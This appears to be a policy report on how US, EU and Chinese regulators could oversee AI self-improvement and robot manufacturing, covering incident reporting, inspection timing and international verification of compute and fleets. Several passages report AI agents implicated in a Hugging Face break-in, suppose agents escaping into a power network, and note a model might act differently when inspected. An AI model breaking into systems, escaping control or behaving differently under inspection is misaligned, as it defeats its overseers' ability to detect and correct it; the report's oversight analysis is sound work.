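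In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and most industrial robots and consumer products need no advance federal approval. China approves car models before sale. A committee under China's industry ministry published a plan in early 2026 for a system of humanoid robot standards, one part of which covers safety and ethics. Much of that system is still unwritten, and most Chinese standards of this kind are voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires them.

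Product law addresses faults that many machines share. European assessors approve a type of machine rather than each copy, and an American recall covers every vehicle with the defect. These rules work well when the fault is in the original design and shows up in a single machine, but less well when an update introduces the fault after the sale, or when machines that behave sensibly alone cause a hazard together, as the Apollo Go taxis did in Wuhan.

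Some countries have begun to regulate software updates to cars. A United Nations regulation that applies in the EU requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing updates, and to seek new approval if an update affects something the authorities have already approved. China requires carmakers to file updates with the industry ministry before sending them out. American federal law has no such requirement, so Waymo didn't have to show the road safety agency, NHTSA, the software that made its cars pass school buses before installing it. The UN and Chinese rules could be a model for factory robots and humanoids, but they apply to one update at a time and don't limit how many machines may run the same version.

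The EU's amendment also shows why the definition of "the same machine" matters. Under the AI Act's grace period for high-risk systems, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the new rules begin can keep selling identical units without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. If the coming machinery rules copy this approach, a manufacturer could sell one robot in July 2028 and 100,000 identical ones in later years without meeting the new rules. It would also have a reason to argue that its software updates were not significant changes.

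### Workplaces and roads

Once a robot is working beside people, regulators can act without settling whether it counts as AI. In the US, OSHA has no specific standard for robots but can enforce employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. If an inspector finds an imminent danger and the employer refuses to remove it, OSHA must ask a federal court to stop the work. Chinese officials enforcing the Work Safety Law can order a dangerous operation to stop without going to court. If the company disobeys and an accident is a real possibility, they can have its electricity cut off. In the EU, national inspectors enforce employers' duties, and their powers vary by country.

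Driverless cars usually need permits from state or local authorities, which gives regulators an extra control over them. California used this power when it barred Waymo from freeways, and China used it when it suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan breakdown. An authority can withdraw a permit without proving that every car is defective. Factory robots normally need no such permit, so an inspector has to find a particular hazard or breach before stopping them.

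None of these agencies is likely to notice the software loop. An OSHA inspector in an AI laboratory could check the fire exits and wiring, but would have no duty to examine the model training in the data centre.

### After an accident

Reporting deadlines are shortest for bodily harm and for cyber incidents in China.

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| Fatal work accident, United States | 8 hours |
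| Amputation at work, United States | 24 hours |
| Consumer product that may be seriously hazardous, United States | 24 hours after the company has the information |
| Safety defect in vehicles, United States | 5 working days after the maker identifies it |
| Critical AI safety incident, California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| AI safety incident, New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
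| Work accident, China | 1 hour after the head of the company learns of it |
| Serious cyber incident, China | 1 to 4 hours for most organisations |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving a leading model, EU code of practice | 5 days |

The reporting deadline for an injury starts running almost at once because someone sees the injury, while the deadline for a software incident usually starts when the company realises what has happened. OpenAI's staff did not link their agents to the Hugging Face break-in until almost ten weeks after the first warning sign, so cutting a 15-day deadline to one day would have made little difference.

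The definitions leave gaps as well. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that exposed some data and hurt nobody might therefore not be reportable. The rules for robots have a similar gap. If a hundred machines stop at once without injuring anyone, there may be no reportable accident, even though the event reveals a dangerous shared fault.

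OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about the 2026 incidents, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as The Next Web reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more information about internal use.

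Courts are the last check. From 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules will treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. This gives a robot maker a reason to test updates carefully. The rules help less with a hidden flaw in a model, because an injured person would have to link the harm to a training run from years earlier, perhaps several models back.

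### Growth between inspections

Suppose a regulator checks each project once a year. If a project's capability doubles every three months, it doubles four times between checks and grows 16-fold, compared with twofold if it doubles once a year. In general, capability grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) between checks, where t is the time between checks and d is the doubling time.

| Time between checks | Growth with a three-month doubling time | Growth with a one-year doubling time |
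|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 2.8 times |

In the faster case, California would receive one quarterly summary per three-month doubling. Six doublings would occur in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. If progress accelerated as in Forethought's median case, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that took three months, growth in the first year would be about 30-fold rather than 16-fold.

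These figures describe growth in a quantity such as software efficiency, and danger need not rise in proportion. A model can become 16 times as efficient without gaining any ability that worries an inspector, or it can cross a dangerous threshold during a single doubling. A rule that requires a new check whenever a model improves by a set amount is therefore more useful than a fixed timetable, though developers would usually measure the improvement themselves.

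The one-year figure describes only the number of machines, but their software may change every two weeks. A sensible system would count robots once a year and examine software updates as they come out. Examining updates requires some of the same skills as inspecting an AI laboratory.

### Which state could stop a dangerous project sooner

China has the more direct powers. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, they ordered app stores to remove its app. Neither company could expect a court to overrule the decision quickly. If China's leaders decided that a laboratory's project was dangerous, they could probably stop it within days.

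American officials have a weaker legal position. Just Security points out that the June executive order cites no statute that would support compulsory permits, so courts would quickly block them. A laboratory could challenge an order to stop its research in court, and its model might double in capability during the case. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that the government can move quickly when it finds a law it can use. Axios calls this approach a "shadow AI policy" because officials intervene case by case without spelling out the rules.

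However, officials can only stop a project they know about. Chinese provinces and cities compete to attract AI and robot companies and pay for some of their training centres, so a local official who reports a problem may damage a project they helped to fund. Reports can come late even when the law sets a deadline. After an explosion trapped 22 workers in a Shandong gold mine in January 2021, the authorities learned of it about 30 hours later, despite the one-hour rule in work-safety law. Beijing can punish officials for such delays, and two senior local officials lost their posts, but only after the rescue had started late.

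The United States has more ways for bad news to become public. Newspapers can publish leaks, victims can sue and obtain company records, and California's law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The EU has a confidential reporting tool for people who work at AI companies (Fortune, 2026). A Chinese engineer who went to a foreign newspaper would take a much greater personal risk. But American employees hold shares that would lose value if their company stopped, and OpenAI's agents left warning signs for weeks without any outsider hearing of them.

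Neither government has one body with both technical knowledge and legal authority, a problem Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows most about testing leading models, but it works through voluntary agreements and can't block a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, but only for nuclear risks. In China, several ministries have a stake in AI safety, but none is clearly responsible for assessing the risks of leading models.

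The EU is the least likely to stop a project quickly. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety before its new powers took effect, and that the office has been adding 38 more people since then. But most of the companies it would need to stop do their research outside the EU.

A halt requires discovering the danger, deciding to act and enforcing the decision, and each step takes time. China probably has the advantage in the last two steps, which matter most on the manufacturing path, where a factory is hard to hide and officials can cut off its power. On the software path, discovery is likely to take longest, as it did in the Hugging Face case, so a regulator might gain little by acting in a day rather than a month. The American advantage in press freedom and whistleblowing may help more on that path than China's power to give orders, provided that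 someone inside the laboratory has noticed the problem.

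## What outsiders could check on each path

Within its own country, a regulator can demand documents from a laboratory or cut off a factory's electricity. A foreign government can do neither unless an agreement allows it, and it has more reason to expect lies. *Verification* means checking whether another party is keeping to a rule or agreement without taking its word for it.

Verification requires a rule that two honest inspectors would apply in the same way. For example, they could consistently apply a cap on the number of calculations in a training run, but not a ban on "dangerous AI". Violations must also leave signs that outsiders can observe early enough to respond. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, that inspectors could verify a technical rule perfectly and still not prevent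 the harm if governments chose the wrong rule.

Inspectors will also make mistakes. Suppose they test 100 data centres every month, and the test wrongly flags an innocent site 5% of the time. They will get about 60 false alarms a year. If one site is cheating, its alarm will be hard to tell from the false ones, and governments that have already investigated dozens of innocent sites may not take it seriously. Making the test less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more violations.

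### Detecting a violation in time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of permitted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect that material is missing. Both figures are in the agency's safeguards glossary.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
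|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Ideally, detection would always come before conversion. The detection goals only roughly match the conversion times, and the goal for metal is longer than its conversion time, so even nuclear inspectors can't promise a warning in every case. Governments can gain time by keeping material in forms that are slow to convert. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and many of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

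The same test applies to AI. Suppose an agreement caps a project two doublings below the level governments consider dangerous, and the project breaks the cap just after a routine check.

| | Software efficiency doubles every 3 months | Number of robots doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the dangerous level | 6 months | 48 months |
| Wait for the next routine check | 3 months | 12 months |
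| Analysis of the results | 1 month | 1 month |
| Agreement on a response | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time left to stop the project | none | 33 months |

The allowances for analysis and agreement are guesses, and are probably too optimistic for rival governments. The robot column also assumes that danger depends on the number of machines. If it depends instead on what existing machines do, a software update to the fleet could create the danger overnight, and a yearly count of machines would give no warning.

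### Checks on chips and data centres

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared computing work is what it claims to be, and that the country has no undeclared data centres. Inspectors can succeed at the first task and still fail at the second, as happened with nuclear inspections in Iraq. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for its declared nuclear material, while a secret weapons programme operated in other buildings on the same site.

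Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and follow them to registered data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor new chips and require security features in them. The count sets an upper limit on a country's computing power, but it doesn't show how the chips are used, and it misses smuggled chips and those sold before the counting began.

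The count will also become less informative as software improves. RAND's proposals cover work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay on algorithmic progress is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 next year and 100 the year after, and 100 chips probably use less electricity than a large supermarket.

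Larger sites are hard to hide because of their power and cooling equipment, but satellite images give only a rough count of the chips inside. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so a large addition could go unnoticed. RAND treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. Power meters inside the building would be more accurate, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000, which is enough to count as large-scale work under RAND's definition.

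### Records of computing work

Inspectors would need records to find out what the chips did. A laboratory could save its model at regular points during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but an altered file would no longer match it. Inspectors would pick a few segments of the training at random and re-run them on computers that both sides trust. If a result didn't match its fingerprint, they would investigate.

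Inspectors who checked 300 segments at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if 1% were false, but only about a 3% chance if one in 10,000 were. Honest laboratories could also fail the test, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. RAND lists other unsolved problems, such as code written to pass a partial re-run while doing something else. Inspectors would also have to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done, and the errors of the power meters would affect that check too.

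Baker and colleagues suggest three technical ways to support these records. Chips could log their own work, devices attached to the network could read the data that chips exchange, or sensors could measure power and other physical signals. Chips that log their own work could offer the fullest view, but their maker might have built in a way to cheat. Some network devices and sensors could be added to existing equipment, though nobody has tested them against a determined state.

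Recent tests of secure hardware are discouraging. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device from ordinary electronics for under $1,000, attached it to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are running approved software. With those keys, they could also get around the protections on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which cloud companies can deny to outsiders. In arms control, the party being inspected already has that access because it controls the building.

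Less ambitious checks are closer to use. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the time its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. This could help find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what they are being used for, and it works only on Nvidia's products. American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The more China uses Huawei's chips, the less an agreement can rely on features that American companies install.

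### People and inspections

Staff can explain what a project is for, which power meters cannot show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and possible within a year. Interviews would take place in neutral locations with guarantees of safety. Whistleblowers would need reporting channels that withstand state surveillance, and might receive asylum. The draft treaty on superintelligence also discusses paying them, but notes that a government may see this as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

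The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a secret project. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A software loop that replaced most researchers with AI agents would also remove most of the potential witnesses.

Real people don't decide independently whether to speak out, and fear can keep a large group silent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat. The programme ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

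On-site inspectors could compare the declared equipment with what is in the building and question the people who run it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. That would be less intrusive than searching every computer. Secrecy is still a problem, because an inspector who can read training code can also steal it. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection for much of the Cold War, so the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on "national technical means" such as satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. These would reveal little about a training method.

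### Why better software leaves no physical trace

Enriching uranium requires many centrifuges, which take up space, use electricity and leave particles that inspectors can collect. A better algorithm may be a few lines of code. The data centre running it contains the same chips and draws the same power as before, but each calculation achieves more. Someone can carry the improvement abroad on a memory stick or just remember it.

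Research and work for customers can also look alike when they run on the same chips. A coding agent that repairs a customer's program and one that rewrites the laboratory's training code may be copies of the same model and place similar demands on the hardware. The main training of a large model is easier to recognise because thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of the model generating answers for a grader, which resembles answering customers. Chen and colleagues note that computing work whose results feed back into training inside a laboratory is harder to observe from outside than work done for users. Inspectors could tell research from work for customers by reading the data, but they would then see customers' private information and the laboratory's secrets.

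Even full access might not settle whether a project had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that refined a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It changed the training data and methods, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The result ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, the system detected that its internal test score no longer matched its performance on the outside target, and changed its search accordingly.

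People had set the system's goal and limited what it could try, so the survey doesn't count it as open-ended self-improvement. But if a treaty banned systems that change how they judge their own progress, inspectors might disagree about whether the mid-run change was a violation or sensible error correction. A ban on training without human approval would be clearer, but a laboratory could satisfy it by having an employee click "approve" every hour without reviewing the training.

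The survey, published in July 2026, finds that researchers have not yet produced the methods governance needs to show that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold, and it calls this gap the field's most neglected research niche. The chip and power checks might show that a laboratory had stayed within a computing limit, but such a limit would slow the software loop much less if AI labour can replace most experiments.

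Testing the models themselves could fill part of the gap, since a sudden rise in ability would be a warning even if nobody knew its cause. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the abilities of secret internal systems harder to monitor than those of released systems, and a laboratory could give inspectors an older model. A reward-seeking model might also behave differently when it recognises an inspection.

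### What factories and robots leave behind

The manufacturing path leaves many more physical signs, and outsiders can observe some of them without permission.

| Sign | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New factories, mines and power stations, often long before they open | What the machines inside make |
| Electricity use | Whether a plant is running, and roughly how hard | The product, and power from private generators |
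| Steel and other metals | Growth of heavy industry as a whole | Robots, which need too little metal to stand out |
| Motors, ball screws and trade data | How many robots a country could build with imported parts | Parts made at home, and parts that go into other products |
| Factory visits | The number and type of machines, and what they are making that day | The software, and what it will do after the next update |

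Metal use is a good measure of an industrial explosion but a poor measure of robot production. A million humanoid robots weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 70,000 tonnes in total. Even if they were solid steel, that would be only about 0.007% of the close to a billion tonnes of steel China makes a year. But the factories, power lines and machine tools of a fast-growing automated economy would raise demand for metal across the country. Outsiders could also estimate the economy's energy use, Binder's preferred measure of size, from images of power stations and from fuel imports.

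Specialised parts are more useful than motors for counting robots, because many motors go into cars, drones and household appliances. Most of the ball screws in humanoid joints come from German and Japanese companies, so those companies' exports could help outsiders check a Chinese manufacturer's claims about how many robots it has built. This check would weaken as Chinese suppliers improved.

Visitors to a factory could catch a large gap between declared output and capacity, such as when an owner declares 10,000 robots a year but the plant has room to make 50,000. They still might not learn how capable the robots are, because many impressive robots follow a fixed programme or a remote operator's commands. They could also mistake an advanced robot for an ordinary one if its owner had loaded simpler software before the visit.

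Outsiders can't tell from a count of machines what software directs them or how quickly they could change purpose. In 2020, a General Motors plant in Indiana that made car parts began delivering ventilators about a month after the company agreed to build them. The company had to find parts, train workers and set up a new production line. A factory full of general-purpose robots might need only the parts, a design and new software. Robots that carry crates in a warehouse could perhaps carry ammunition within a day.

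An agreement could lengthen the conversion time, as the Iran deal did. Governments could require fixed tooling that can make only certain products, keep spare parts under seal, or require two separate organisations to approve each fleet update. These measures would make robots less flexible, and flexibility is the main reason to buy them. The approval rule would also be hard to verify, because the manufacturer might keep a hidden way to send updates without approval.

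### Missile counting and chemical inspections

Arms inspectors have counted machines successfully. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories for thirteen years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so the Americans measured what came through the gate and used X-rays to check for the banned type. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, gave each missile a unique identifier and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

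Inspectors could watch the gate of a robot factory as they did with missiles, and an identifier on each robot would help them track it. But the missile inspectors relied on physical differences between permitted and banned weapons, whereas two robots with different software may be physically identical. There will also be far more robots than missiles. Inspections also depend on political goodwill. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

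Missile software is a closer parallel to robot software. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The pledge may have improved relations, but a government planning its defences couldn't rely on it. Similarly, a promise that a fleet of robots will do only civilian work is little evidence of what the fleet could do tomorrow.

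The Chemical Weapons Convention covers factories that have both peaceful and military uses. It bans toxic chemicals by purpose, so a company may use a substance to make plastics but not weapons. Companies declare their production of listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects a selection of sites. In 2023, the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

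Verifying what a country declares is easier than finding what it hides. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, as well as chlorine, which is so common in industry that the convention doesn't list it for routine declaration. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so, probably because a mistaken accusation would hurt the country that made it. Members of an AI agreement could be just as unwilling to use such a right.

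The best idea the manufacturing path could take from the Chemical Weapons Convention is to make purpose the legal test and inspect for physical signs of it. A chemical inspector looks for corrosion-resistant equipment or protective clothing that a plastics factory wouldn't need. An inspector at a robot factory could look for weapon mounts, armour or an unexplained store of batteries. Inspectors would find few such signs on the software path, because a laboratory that serves customers needs much the same equipment as one that automates its own research.

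### When official words mislead

If physical signs are weak, governments may look for evidence in speeches, plans and company announcements. Qian warns that Western analysts who search for "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement" in China will miss the same work described in other terms. The Shanghai Innovation Institute described its "self-evolving" system in terms of "agentic capability" and the state's targets for adopting AI. When MiniMax reported how much of its new code AI wrote, it said only that it was approaching "infinite agent scaling". Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement.

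Qian doesn't think the laboratories are hiding anything. Automating code is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers have little reason to adopt American terms. State-backed laboratories describe their work in the language of official policy, which helps them justify it.

Words can also change meaning. In 2017, analysts could safely read the Chinese term 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI". The 2026 Five-Year Plan uses it separately from the term for general-purpose large models, so Qian reads it there as AGI. A count of how often the term appeared over the decade would therefore mix the two meanings.

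Official American language has become misleading too. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a search of its documents for "superintelligence" would find statements about ordinary chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese government's statement on the same meeting, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to "AI".

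Verifiers would do better to ask about activities. They could ask laboratories what share of experiments agents start without approval, whether records of agents' work are used to train the next model, and how much computing power is reserved for the laboratory's own research. They could ask robot makers who can issue a fleet update and whether data from the robots trains models for other purposes. These questions mean the same thing in Beijing and San Francisco, though outsiders would still need a way to check the answers.

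### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they began a new dialogue in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In November, Bessent said they also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

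The published arrangements contain no limit that inspectors could verify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also works only if the country with the problem recognises it and chooses to report it. In the Hugging Face case, even an honest American government could have sent its alert very late, because OpenAI didn't yet know its own agents were responsible.

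The channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents escaped into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might think the American military had attacked, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose and didn't verify anything either. Clear thresholds would make an AI channel more useful, and they should cover machines as well as models. If a fleet of robots stopped working at a port, the country that had bought them might suspect sabotage.

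At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a bar on launching any major military operation without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Outsiders can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for approval, and an operator could change the setting in seconds. The 1994 pledge on missile targets had a similar problem. "Major" is also undefined, so the two governments could disagree about a violation even if they knew all the facts.

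### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is closer to a verification agreement, though it is still a set of aims. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI does good.

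Burnham's statement names recursive self-improvement as a danger, while the published terms of the US–China dialogue do not. But the aim of ensuring that people can step in is hard to test. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An inspector can't certify that a laboratory controls its models if the laboratory cannot establish this itself.

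Independent checks are more promising, but how much they catch depends largely on what the experts may see. If they can test only released models, checks under the Compact will miss most of the software loop. The experts would need access to internal models, staff and records of agents' work. Burnham has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations, but companies can refuse.

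The institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. A first version of the Compact could require measures that inspectors can already check, such as a register of large data centres, confidential interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. Checks built into chips could be added later if they withstood attacks by the hardware's owners. A register of robots could record the size of each large fleet, its software version and the organisations able to change that software. Inspectors could verify fleet size fairly well, but they would need access to the manufacturer's update system to check the rest.

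Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to join for such an agreement to work. Inspectors would need American participation to enter most of the leading laboratories, and Chinese participation to visit the factories that install more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

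## Who gains power on each path, and what rivalry adds

The United States and China will weigh any agreement against what they could gain without one. A government that expects the software loop to make its country dominant will want a great deal in return for slowing down. A rival that fears being dominated may cut corners on safety to keep up.

### Who controls each loop

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in the Forethought essay that defines the three loops that power goes to whoever owns the inputs a loop needs. The software loop needs only existing chips and good algorithms, so they expect it to start in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* cites an estimate that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power in April 2025 and China had 15%. If the leader pulled far enough ahead, one country or even one company could end up holding power.

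In the chip technology loop, the owners of chips and algorithms would still direct the work, but they would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those suppliers would have indirect power because they could delay the work. For example, Rhodium Group reports that two South Korean companies make about 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes the rest.

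The chip production loop also needs mines, builders and power companies. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to be more involved in this loop, because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules. It suggests that authoritarian countries may generally have this advantage over democracies. It also expects this loop to spread power most widely, because so many countries and companies would take part.

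### How widely the manufacturing path spreads power

China's share of robot production is a reason to doubt that last prediction. Chinese suppliers installed 195,000 industrial robots in China in 2025, according to Xinhua, or nearly a third of all the industrial robots installed worldwide. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Estimates of total humanoid shipments in that period range from 19,100 to more than 30,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that two companies, Agibot and Unitree, have about three-quarters of the market.

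Components are more evenly spread, with one large exception. The shares below come from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge*.

| Component | China | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets for motors | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3%, others 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20%, others 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15%, others 15% |
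| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15%, others 35% |

A country gains the most power by supplying parts that nobody else can replace quickly. In April 2025, Elon Musk complained that a Chinese block on magnet exports had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Tom's Hardware. That October, China announced that it would require licences even for foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, then postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

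Rhodium Group cites an average lead time of about eight years for new rare earth mines outside China. If automated industry doubled every 2.2 years, as in Binder's model with household consumption included, it would grow about 12-fold in that time. Governments in such an economy would surely build mines faster than they do now, but the first few doublings could still depend on Chinese magnets.

Other countries can obstruct China too, by withholding memory chips, chipmaking machines or ball screws. So for now the manufacturing path spreads power in the sense that several countries could each stop the others, but this may not last. Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in everything from minerals to AI models, and the United States would need its allies to achieve the same.

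Control of the machines could also be more concentrated than ownership. A thousand factories in 30 countries might own humanoid robots from the same two manufacturers, and each manufacturer could change how they behave with a software update to its whole fleet. Counting the owners would be misleading about who could direct the machines in a crisis.

### How each path depends on the other

Robots need good software to be useful, and AI developers need the chips and electricity that industry supplies. China is short of chips, while the United States is short of electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the projected American figure. But Huawei's leading system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing work, so those data centres would do only as much computing as about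 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped ones. That would still match American computing power if China could make the chips.

American robot makers have the opposite problem, since they depend on Asian components. In August 2026, the United States began reviewing imports of advanced foreign robots. In *US Restrictions on Humanoid Robot Imports Temporarily Curb Chinese Competition* (2026), TrendForce expects the review to help Tesla and other American companies in their home market for a while, but not to end their need for those components. A humanoid may also contain around 1,000 older-style chips for jobs such as controlling motors, and China makes 40% of the world's supply.

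### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Forethought describes three ways the loops might combine. It doesn't say which country each scenario favours, so the last column is an inference from its account of who controls each loop.

| Scenario | Course of events | Country probably favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Software and chip technology don't accelerate progress by themselves. All three loops together start at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually become extremely fast. | China, if it can obtain or make enough chips |
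| Bumpy | Software improves rapidly but slows after about a thousandfold gain. The slower loops take over later. | The United States at first, then uncertain |
| Rapid | Software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. | The United States |

Progress in the gradual scenario can eventually become fast because the limits are so distant. Forethought roughly estimates that software could become a trillion times as efficient, better chip technology could add a factor of a million, and producing more chips could add a factor of 100,000 without using energy from space. It gives software alone about a 50% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together about 90%. Neither figure accounts for regulation, war or other human obstacles.

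In the rapid scenario, China would have little time to respond and a strong reason to act before the gap opened. In the gradual scenario, American officials would have years to watch China's industry grow and try to block it. The bumpy scenario may be the hardest to manage, because American leaders would know that their country's large lead was temporary and would be tempted to use it before it faded.

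### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. Once AI and robots can do all the work, however, a country can turn output into more workers, and its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

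Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. The growth rate is proportional to output. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another, so it grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 5%. After five years, it is three times as large, and after nine years, 11 times. The formula gives it infinite output after ten years, so the formula can apply only until growth nears physical limits. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

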